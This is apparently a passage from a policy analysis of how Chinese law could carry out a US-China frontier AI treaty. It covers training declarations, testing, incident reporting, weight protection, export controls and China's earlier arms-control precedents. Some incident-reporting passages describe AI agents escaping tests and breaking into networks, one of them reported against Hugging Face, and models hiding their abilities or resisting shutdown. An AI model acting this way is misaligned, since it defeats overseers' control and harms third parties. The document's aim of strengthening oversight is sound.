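Heron would have no new duties on the day China signed. The 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties sorts agreements by who must approve them. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, including any that conflict with Chinese law. If it decides to ratify, the president then does so. The State Council approves a second group, and ministries can conclude minor agreements themselves and only have to register them.

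Negotiators therefore have some choice about what form an agreement takes. The incident channel with Washington could be based on an agreement between two governments, or even two departments, without a vote in the legislature. An agreement that let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centers would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

China's constitution does not settle whether a ratified treaty applies directly in domestic law. Some statutes require courts to apply treaties in particular fields, such as shipping, but penalizing AI companies for breaching a treaty duty would in practice require a domestic rule. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits the state to implementing its treaties, provided that doing so does not harm sovereignty, security or the public interest. Foreign negotiators would want to know how Beijing interprets that exception.

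The CAC's quickest instrument is a departmental rule. As well as needing a basis in higher law before it adds obligations, such a rule has other limits:

- It may not increase the powers of the department that issues it.
- It may not create a new administrative license, which requires a law or a State Council regulation or decision.
- Where no higher law sets a penalty, it can provide only for warnings, public criticism and small fines, normally up to 100,000 yuan.

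The ban on new licenses probably helps explain why officials call the approval of chatbots a "filing". The limit on fines would seriously weaken enforcement of a treaty on training runs. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A fine of 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, would not deter anyone who could afford such a run.

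The State Council could create a license and set heavier penalties by regulation, without going through the legislature. China would need a statute to create new crimes, or if the treaty contradicted an existing law. Most of the first four duties could therefore take effect through State Council regulations, without waiting for the stalled general AI law.

### Declaring training runs

The algorithm registry is a poor place to declare training, because companies register when they launch a service, often months after training ends. But officials already have a threshold they could use. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on large models that meet any one of three conditions. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong 2026) lists these as 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. California uses the same figure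 for training operations.

The computing threshold might miss leading Chinese models. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters to process each token, a short piece of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. A model with two trillion parameters that used 50 billion of them at a time and was trained on 30 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a tenth of the threshold.

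Rong puts Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 above two trillion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion. Some models of this size could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so negotiators would need a lower threshold or a second test to cover them. Parameter count would work as the second test because developers choose it before training, but the top-ten condition would not, since a model's rank isn't known until after training.

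The smallest adequate change would be a State Council regulation requiring developers to declare large runs and data centers to report customers who rent enough chips for one. If the CAC relied on the Cybersecurity Law's AI clause instead, Heron's lawyers could reasonably argue that the clause is a general policy statement and does not authorize a new duty. Undeclared runs would be fairly hard to hide from the Chinese state. At the speed assumed above, such a run would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or about 58 days on 50,000. Planning officials review the energy use of large data centers before construction, so they know where many of these chips are.

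Training abroad is a bigger gap. The proposed export controls would give automatic licenses to Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centers overseas, according to Xinhua. If the declaration duty applied only to data centers in China, Heron could train in Southeast Asia and declare nothing. The duty would have to cover Chinese companies' training abroad as well as data centers in China. Hong Kong would need its own arrangement, because mainland AI rules do not apply there and Beijing decides separately whether a treaty extends to the city.

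### Testing before release

New tests in TC260's standard would be enough for Heron's public chatbot. But the treaty's duty would start earlier, when the first employee outside the development team used the model, and the Interim Measures do not cover internal use. The Measures may also not cover a laboratory that publishes a model's weights but runs no chatbot or API, because such a laboratory arguably offers no service. This gap matters more for universities and small companies, since the best-known Chinese developers usually publish weights and also run a chatbot or API.

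A mandatory standard might close part of the gap without new legislation, because the Standardization Law bans producing substandard goods as well as selling them. Officials could argue that a trained model is already a product while it is still on Heron's servers. That would stretch a law written for ordinary goods and services, and a State Council regulation would be a much safer legal basis.

### Reporting incidents

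China's rules come closest to the treaty on how quickly incidents must be reported. The CAC's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in mainland China or provides services through one, which includes every AI company. The measures divide incidents into four levels, and operators must report all but the lowest.

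| Who has the incident | First report | If the incident is in the top two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | To the sector's regulator and the police within 1 hour | The regulator tells the CAC and the police ministry within 30 minutes |
| Central government body | To its own cyberspace office within 2 hours | That office tells the CAC within 1 hour |
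| Any other operator, including Heron | To the provincial CAC office within 4 hours | The provincial office tells the national CAC within 1 hour |

The national CAC should therefore learn of a major incident at Heron within about five hours, leaving 19 of the treaty's 24 hours to inform other governments. Heron could send the basic facts first and the causes later, with a full report within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

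The definition of a cybersecurity incident is a bigger problem than the deadline. An incident must harm a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it. The possible causes include attacks, software faults and human error, so the measures already cover some AI incidents, although they do not mention AI.

If hackers broke into Heron and copied its weights, Heron would probably have to report it. A direct loss of five million yuan is one way for an incident to reach the second level, but Heron could claim that copying a file caused no direct loss. If Heron's agent escaped from a test and disabled a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the damage, but it would be unclear whether Heron had to report anything, because its own network had worked normally. If the model hid its abilities from testers or resisted a shutdown command, nobody would have to report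 it, because no network was harmed.

Reports from victims are a poor substitute for reports from developers. When OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform could see an intrusion, but OpenAI was better placed to know what the agents had been told to do and whether other copies were running. A hospital in China facing a similar intrusion would know even less than Hugging Face did.

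The CAC could fix much of this by amending its own measures. It could define an AI incident to include theft of weights and an agent acting outside its test environment, and require the developer as well as the victim to report it. The Cybersecurity Law already requires network operators to report incidents, so the amendment would have a legal basis for incidents that harm a network. A State Council regulation would be a safer legal basis for reporting near misses, such as a model resisting shutdown in a laboratory. The voluntary emergency response guide could supply some of the incident categories.

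Passing the report to Washington would be a separate step, which the measures do not mention and another rule may hinder. Provisions issued in 2021 require companies to report flaws in their own network products to the industry ministry within two days, and forbid anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. If Heron's agent had escaped through an unknown flaw in widely used software, Heron could not simply brief American engineers about it.

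The Chinese government could send the warning itself, but officials would have to decide within hours whether to reveal a flaw that their own intelligence services might want to use. American officials would also be tempted to keep such a flaw secret.

The incident channel agreed in September doesn't resolve these questions. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Reports of an accident with a military AI system might therefore go through a different channel, and the civilian reporting measures would not produce the information for them.

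### Protecting weights

Chinese companies already have a general duty to protect their networks. The graded protection scheme sorts systems by how much damage a failure would do and sets stricter security requirements for higher grades. According to Asia Society, a bureau of the police ministry enforces it. The scheme covers Heron's training cluster even if the model is never released to the public, so it avoids the internal-use gap. But it was not designed for cases where stealing a single file could give criminals a frontier model. A mandatory standard could require developers to keep frontier weights in a high-security system and restrict who can copy them.

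Officials have considered harsher penalties for theft. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report from July, says officials discussed treating the theft or leak of proprietary model technology as an offense under the National Security Law. Punishing thieves would support the treaty, but it would not specify how well Heron had to guard the file.

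Open-weight release could defeat the purpose of this duty. Heron could protect its weights perfectly for six months and then post them online, where would-be thieves could download them legally. A treaty meant to prevent theft would probably also need a duty not to spread the most dangerous models.

### The October export controls

China's proposed export controls come closest to such a duty. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of exports that are banned or require a license. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including some chip designs. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) goes through the draft item by item, and Xinhua reports the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the exceptions.

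| Proposed treatment | Main AI examples |
|---|---|
| Ban | Models trained on "core data" and offered as a service; high-performance agents for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work; technology for generating and mutating malicious code |
| License | Models above the thresholds for computing, parameters or ranking; models trained on "important data"; advanced agents; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 chips |
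| Automatic license or similar easing | New open-source releases; restricted models on a company's own cloud abroad; joint research using foreign resources |
| No control | Access through an API, app or website; technology that is already public |

"Core data" is the most sensitive category in China's Data Security Law, and "important data" ranks below it. Whether a company needs an export license for its technology depends on whether the technology itself leaves China. Heron would need a license to install its model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to let the same customer use the model through an API. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the same distinction.

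The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. The requirement that companies register before exporting a listed technology took effect immediately, and Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Propose Export Bans and Limits on 40 Technologies* (2026) notes that it covers exports already under way. Registration is not a license, and within a week Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing.

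#### A duty not to spread dangerous models

The export controls have a firmer legal basis than the CAC's review of chatbots. The Commerce Ministry's *Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026) cites the Foreign Trade Law, which authorizes the ministry to draw up and adjust the catalogue with other departments. The ministries could therefore add a category for models that fail a test on biological weapons without a new statute, provided that the category fits the law's grounds for control. Unlike the Interim Measures, the controls also apply to a model that Heron has never offered to the public in China.

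Some of the stated aims would suit a treaty too. The spokesperson said that "non-state actors" could use the listed hacking technology against critical systems, and controls would help keep AI under human control. Bessent gave much the same reason for talking to Beijing in May.

However, the current controls would do little to stop the release of a dangerous open-weight model. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans the Export of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that past open-source releases are exempt and future ones can receive automatic licenses, which the ministry says officials issue almost as soon as a company applies. AI Safety in China described the controls in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

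The thresholds also measure a model's size and rank more than its danger. A small model trained to design toxins could fall below all of them. The ban on malicious-code technology addresses a dangerous ability, but a general-purpose model may write such code just as well as a specialized tool, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how officials interpret it. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier access to technology for joint projects, but a treaty against the spread of dangerous models could hardly exempt one party's partners.

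China's motives for the export controls are mixed. In July a contributor to DigiChina's forum was unsure whether the talk of controls came from worry about alignment, meaning whether AI pursues the goals its makers intend, or from fear of losing know-how. There is good evidence for the second motive. Rong traces the controls partly to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. Analysts in the state media report *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) also stressed the outflow of core technology. The export control list also includes solar panel manufacturing, which is unrelated to the risk of AI escaping human control.

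The controls could still serve a treaty despite their mixed motives, because a customs officer can stop a shipment whatever the original reason for the rule. The smallest legal change would be to deny automatic licenses to open-weight models that fail a test for severe dangers. This would need only a few lines in the catalogue, but it would conflict with a release strategy that serves China well. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) warns that China would see American pressure on open models as a way to hold back its competitiveness.

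Beijing might still move in this direction for its own reasons. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that the government may introduce different levels of control for open models. The test would be whether the system ever stopped a developer from publishing the weights of a leading Chinese model.

### Which agencies would do the work

Each treaty duty would involve a different part of the government. The planning agency and the industry ministry know most about data centers, the CAC approves public services, and the police ministry oversees network protection. The Commerce Ministry handles exports, and the Foreign Ministry would probably deal with inspectors. A single incident, such as a stolen model turning up abroad, could involve all of them and the Ministry of State Security.

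Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, meaning that the people who can test frontier models lack power over companies, while the agencies with that power lack the skill to test them. No Chinese body both specializes in evaluating frontier models and has authority across the relevant fields. The Foreign Ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the others. The Commerce Ministry has power over exports, but the planning agency can step in when a case involves strategic technology.

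China has capable testers, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but Asia Society sees no sign that they work as closely with developers as the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does. The Chinese testers also do not appear to have a way to test models under classified conditions with the security services. Classified testing would matter for biological weapons, where a realistic test may contain information that nobody should publish.

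The State Council could name a lead agency and order the others to cooperate, so this part needs only a decision. It would take longer to hire biologists and security engineers, give them access to unreleased models and make sure that officials act on what they find. The United States has made only partial progress on this. CAISI cannot block a model's release, and officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations for now.

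### What a foreign government could check

Suppose the Chinese government built all this and told Washington that Heron's model had passed. The Americans could read Heron's short public registry entry, but not the test questions or self-assessment it gave the CAC in confidence. They would not know how thorough the tests had been, or whether the tested version was the one now in use.

More paperwork would not make the domestic system sufficient for verifying a treaty, because it is designed to catch companies that mislead the state, and international inspectors must also be able to catch a state that helps its companies mislead others. A strict regulator could even make concealment easier, since officials who know about every large training run would know which ones to omit from the list they give inspectors.

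Chinese law would also need to protect people who cooperated with inspectors. Under the Data Security Law, companies need official approval to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies. An international inspectorate might not count as either, but a careful company would ask first. The Counter-Espionage Law covers the illegal supply of documents and data related to national security. An engineer at Heron would want a clear legal exemption before showing training logs to a foreign visitor. The natural way to provide one would be for the Standing Committee to ratify the treaty, followed by a statute on inspectors' access and immunity.

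Some checks would be fairly practical. Inspectors could visit a declared data center, count its chips and check whether its electricity use was consistent with the training run Heron had reported. To limit what they learned about Heron's methods, they could question the model in a secure room on Heron's own computers, then compare a digital fingerprint of its weights with that of the version serving customers. These checks would not reveal an undeclared second data center, and every visitor with access to the computers would add to the risk of theft that the fourth duty is supposed to reduce.

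Reciprocity would be difficult too. If Heron had to open its unreleased models to inspectors, Beijing would expect Anthropic and OpenAI to do the same. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers think a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the model, and that people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

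MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem by not negotiating commitments. They want regular exchanges between technical experts, in which neither government makes its own precautions depend on the other's. They interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as the two governments jointly announcing a restraint that each wanted anyway. Such exchanges need little verification, but they give neither side much reason to accept a limit that would put it at a disadvantage, such as delaying a model that its rival might release first.

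China's open-weight models are the one area where foreigners can already check a good deal without Beijing's permission. Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi K3, test it for dangerous abilities and compare the results with what its developer reported, which nobody can do independently with a closed American model. But outsiders can run these tests only after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled, and they can't test a model that exists only on Heron's servers.

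## Whether domestic rules came first in China's earlier treaties

To carry out an AI treaty, China would have to write new regulations and probably a statute on inspectors' powers. It has done similar work for agreements on chemical weapons, nuclear exports and gases that damage the ozone layer. In most cases, China took on the obligations before it had the domestic rules in place, the opposite of what we would expect if domestic rules prepare a country to commit. In the two cases where the rules did come first, officials wrote them after China had signed the agreement or when it was about to join.

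Two groups of supplier countries in the table, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, coordinate controls on nuclear exports. Their guidelines are not legally binding, so they are weaker commitments than the treaties. The Kigali Amendment added HFCs, a newer family of refrigerants, to the ozone agreement because they warm the climate.

| Commitment | China's acceptance | Main domestic rules | When the rules came |
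|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed January 1993, ratified April 1997 | Regulations of December 1995 | Between signature and ratification |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined March 1992 | Nuclear export regulations of September 1997 | Five years after |
| Zangger Committee | Joined October 1997 | The same regulations | Five weeks before |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Joined May 2004 | Stricter export regulations of November 2006 | Two and a half years after |
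| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Joined 1991 | Ozone regulation of June 2010 | Nineteen years after |
| Kigali Amendment | Ratified June 2021 | Revised ozone regulation of December 2023 | Two and a half years after |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty | Signed September 1996, not ratified | An agency to prepare for implementation | Preparation without ratification |

### Chemical weapons

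The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest of these agreements to a possible AI treaty, because it lets international inspectors visit ordinary companies. Foreign Minister Qian Qichen signed it in Paris on 13 January 1993, according to Our China Story's *China signed Chemical Weapons Convention*. The State Council issued its *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995) almost three years later. The legislature's Standing Committee approved ratification in 1996, and China completed the process on 25 April 1997, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) and the ministry's report to a review conference.

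The 1995 regulations divide chemicals into four categories. Companies must report what they make, trade and use, and they need a permit to produce most of the listed substances. Only designated plants may make the most dangerous ones. A company that hides data or obstructs officials can be fined up to 50,000 yuan, and one that keeps producing unlawfully after a warning can be fined up to 200,000 yuan.

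China was evidently preparing to ratify the convention, which it had already signed, when it issued the regulations. Their categories closely follow the convention's lists, down to the special treatment of organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. A ministry concerned only with factory safety is unlikely to have chosen that classification. However, the regulations never mention the convention, and Article 1 gives only domestic aims, namely better administration, public safety and protection of the environment.

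*China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion article from the state media outlet CGTN, says China joined because it had suffered chemical attacks in the Second World War and wanted trade and technology for its chemical industry. The trade motive is plausible, since the convention restricts sales of some chemicals to countries outside it. China may also have waited for the United States, which ratified on the same day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022). But both governments also had reason to join before the convention took effect four days later.

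China has since received 710 inspections, according to a Foreign Ministry count up to March 2025. An office in the industry ministry coordinates the work, and a joint meeting of the relevant departments settles larger questions. The same ministry also co-signs AI rules. China therefore has experience admitting foreign inspectors to commercial sites and getting several ministries to carry out one treaty.

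The disputes concern what China has not declared. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, China acknowledged a small past weapons program and says it has dismantled it, but earlier US assessments accused it of declaring too little. The US government's 2012 report did not raise this issue. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department later could not determine whether China was meeting all its obligations, because of research on drugs and toxins that might also have military uses. The Washington Times (2025) described a more recent report as finding that China appeared to be violating the convention. Routine inspections cover declared plants, so they cannot settle suspicions about military laboratories.

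### Nuclear exports

China began selling nuclear materials abroad in 1981 without international safeguards, the checks that keep civilian material out of weapons. It did so mainly to earn foreign currency, according to an American intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026). China also helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. When it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, its export controls were still rudimentary. Xu (2019) recounts in *China's evolving nuclear export control regime* that the state nuclear corporation approved its own subsidiaries' exports and that the Foreign Ministry did not always hear about sensitive sales. Xu works for a subsidiary of that corporation's successor, which makes the criticism more credible.

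In May 1997 the State Council issued the *Circular of the State Council Concerning the Relevant Issues in Strict Implementation* (1997) on nuclear export policy, which cited China's membership of the treaty. Full regulations followed on 10 September. They limited nuclear exports to designated companies and required buyers' governments to promise peaceful use, accept safeguards and not resell without China's approval, according to a summary from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. China joined the Zangger Committee, its first multilateral export control group, on 16 October, according to the U.S. State Department's *China's Nuclear and Related Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998).

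American reactor technology was a major reason for the hurry. Holt, Nikitin and Kerr (2015), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, trace the bargain to 1985, when the two countries signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade. China would give only oral assurances about its exports. According to one congressman, an American ambassador wrote down his understanding of Chinese policy, and the Chinese officials reportedly nodded but did not sign it. Congress then barred trade under the agreement until the president certified that China's policies met certain conditions, and added more after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

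No president issued the certification for twelve years. In 1997 China asked for the agreement to take effect, and American companies lobbied for access to a market worth as much as $50 billion. Shortly before President Jiang Zemin's visit to Washington that October, China promised in writing not to start new nuclear projects in Iran. President Clinton certified the agreement in January 1998 and praised China's new "nationwide export controls". Domestic law helped make an agreement possible in this case, but China wrote that law partly because the Americans wanted it.

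China adjusted its rules after it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The 1997 regulations had banned help to any nuclear facility without safeguards. The 2006 revision also required the buyer's country to have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, as Xu explains.

China's compliance with its nuclear commitments has been mixed. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Chinese government has stopped directly taking part in nuclear proliferation, but that companies and individuals in China still supply weapons-related goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. In March 2025 the United States put a Chinese company on its trade blacklist for contributing to unsafeguarded nuclear work in Pakistan. Xu found that enforcement agencies often had to call the police to detain suspects or seize goods, and that many small exporters had no internal controls. Vann Van Diepen, a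 former American official, was more critical, saying that if a government fails for twenty years to devote enough effort to stopping such sales, "over time it becomes a choice".

China's reactors at Chashma in Pakistan led to a dispute over the state's own conduct. Pakistan does not have safeguards on all its facilities, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines forbid such projects. The United States accepts only the first two of the five reactors, because China had signed those contracts before it joined the group. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials gave vague assurances in 2010 that all exports would follow the guidelines, and many other members took this to mean that an old trade deal also covered the newer reactors. A treaty on AI could lead to similar disputes if it exempted models or contracts that existed before China joined.

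### The ozone layer

In 1991, China joined the Montreal Protocol and its 1990 amendment, which set up a fund to help developing countries replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China became a major recipient. Its comprehensive regulation of these chemicals, the *Regulation on the Administration of Ozone Depleting Substances* (2010), did not take effect until 1 June 2010. Under Article 1, one of the regulation's purposes is to fulfill China's treaty obligations.

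By then China had closed all its plants for CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, well ahead of the protocol's schedule, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China*. Before 2010 it had relied on a national phase-out plan, a coordinating group drawn from seventeen ministries and agencies, and international money for factories that switched to other products. The 2010 regulation added annual quotas for producers and users, and fines of about $150,000 for illegal production. China therefore carried out a demanding treaty for almost two decades without a dedicated national regulation.

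For the Kigali Amendment, China started drafting domestic rules earlier but again finished them late. IGSD's *China Issues Amended Regulation to Strengthen Its HFC Phasedown* (2024) dates China's ratification to June 2021 and notes that the final regulation came more than three years after the public draft. Since the regulation was not ready until December 2023, officials must have published the draft before ratification. They did add HFCs to the list of controlled substances in 2021.

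The main failure in this record involved CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam. In 2019 an international team of atmospheric scientists traced at least 40 percent of an unexpected global rise in emissions to eastern China. The rise had begun several years after the 2010 regulation took effect, so neither the treaty nor the domestic rules had prevented it. Emissions then fell sharply. The scientists found the source using air samples from South Korea and Japan, so they did not need China's permission.

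### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty would be one of the easier treaties for China to implement, because only the state tests nuclear weapons and there are no thousands of companies to supervise. China announced a halt to testing in 1996 and signed the treaty on 24 September that year. By 2010 it had set up an agency to prepare for implementation, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2010). China still had not ratified the treaty in August 2026, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

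Chinese officials and commentators have attributed the delay to the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. Two weeks later Sha Zukang, a senior Chinese arms control official, said that ratification was "only a matter of time" but that American approval would "facilitate" it, according to The Independent. *US can untie the nuclear knot*, a 2014 opinion article in China Daily, attributed the Chinese legislature's hesitation to American behavior. Blaming the United States is convenient for Beijing, which may also want to keep the option of testing as it expands its arsenal. Either way, a shortage of laws or officials does not explain the delay.

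China held firm on two demands during the CTBT negotiations. It wanted protection against abuse of on-site inspections, and it wanted the treaty to take effect only after all states able to test had joined. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a broadly sympathetic report from Stanford University, says that Beijing was not entirely satisfied with the final text but accepted it as the best available. The treaty includes the second demand, which is one reason it is still not in force.

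In February 2026 the United States accused China for the first time of breaking its commitment, with a secret test on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation "completely groundless". *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart that day. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, and these events were far smaller. A Norwegian seismic institute could neither confirm nor refute the claim. On-site inspections might help, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. By September the two governments were quietly discussing China's nuclear arsenal amid the same doubts, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal.

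### What the sequence suggests about AI

In these cases, China usually joined the treaty first, or wrote domestic rules once it knew roughly what an agreement would require. It never wrote rules for its own purposes, gained experience with them and then joined because it was ready. Its attitude could also change faster than its laws. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, point out that China had attacked the non-proliferation, chemical weapons and test ban treaties for years before it accepted them in the 1990s.

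The AI rules would therefore be an unusual starting point for a treaty. Officials wrote them before any treaty on frontier AI existed, so the rules could not adopt treaty definitions the way the chemical regulations did. If China were preparing to ratify such a treaty, the most likely sign would be a new State Council regulation with thresholds and reporting duties close to the treaty's. More chatbot filings would give foreign governments much weaker evidence. China also followed the older pattern with the World AI Cooperation Organization, signing its founding agreement without having a general AI law.

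The record also weakens the opposite argument, that China cannot commit because its current rules neglect severe risks. China had no comprehensive ozone regulation in 1991 and only weak nuclear export controls in 1992. But because the rules came late, exporters were poorly supervised, and the government faced violations that it either could not or would not stop. A model's weights would be much easier to smuggle than a shipment of machine parts.

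Outside incentives seem to explain China's treaty decisions better than domestic readiness does. China gained access to reactor technology in 1998 and received money to replace CFCs. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day as the United States, and neither country has ratified the test ban treaty. An AI agreement might need similar incentives, such as equal limits on American developers or access to advanced chips. The 1997 nuclear bargain is a precedent for a trade that Sheehan opposes, in which Washington relaxes technology controls in return for safety measures.

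These conclusions rest on a few hand-picked cases, and China eventually accepted most of the agreements. A fuller comparison would include treaties it refused, such as the ban on anti-personnel landmines, and might show a different sequence. The order of events also does not prove what caused them. In the 1990s, China was poorer and wanted foreign technology it could not make itself. It is now one of the two leading AI powers, so other governments have less to offer it and more reason to fear it.

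AI also differs from the substances these agreements cover. Factories could replace CFCs with other chemicals and keep making refrigerators, but a country that gives up a more capable model has no equally useful substitute. Inspectors can count reactors and compare a chemical plant's records with its stocks, but outsiders still could not settle whether a small tremor in western China was a nuclear explosion. Copying a model's weights causes no tremor and releases no gas that a station in South Korea could measure. The nearest equivalent to a controlled material is the advanced chip. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center, but they could not tell from the number what a model trained there can do.
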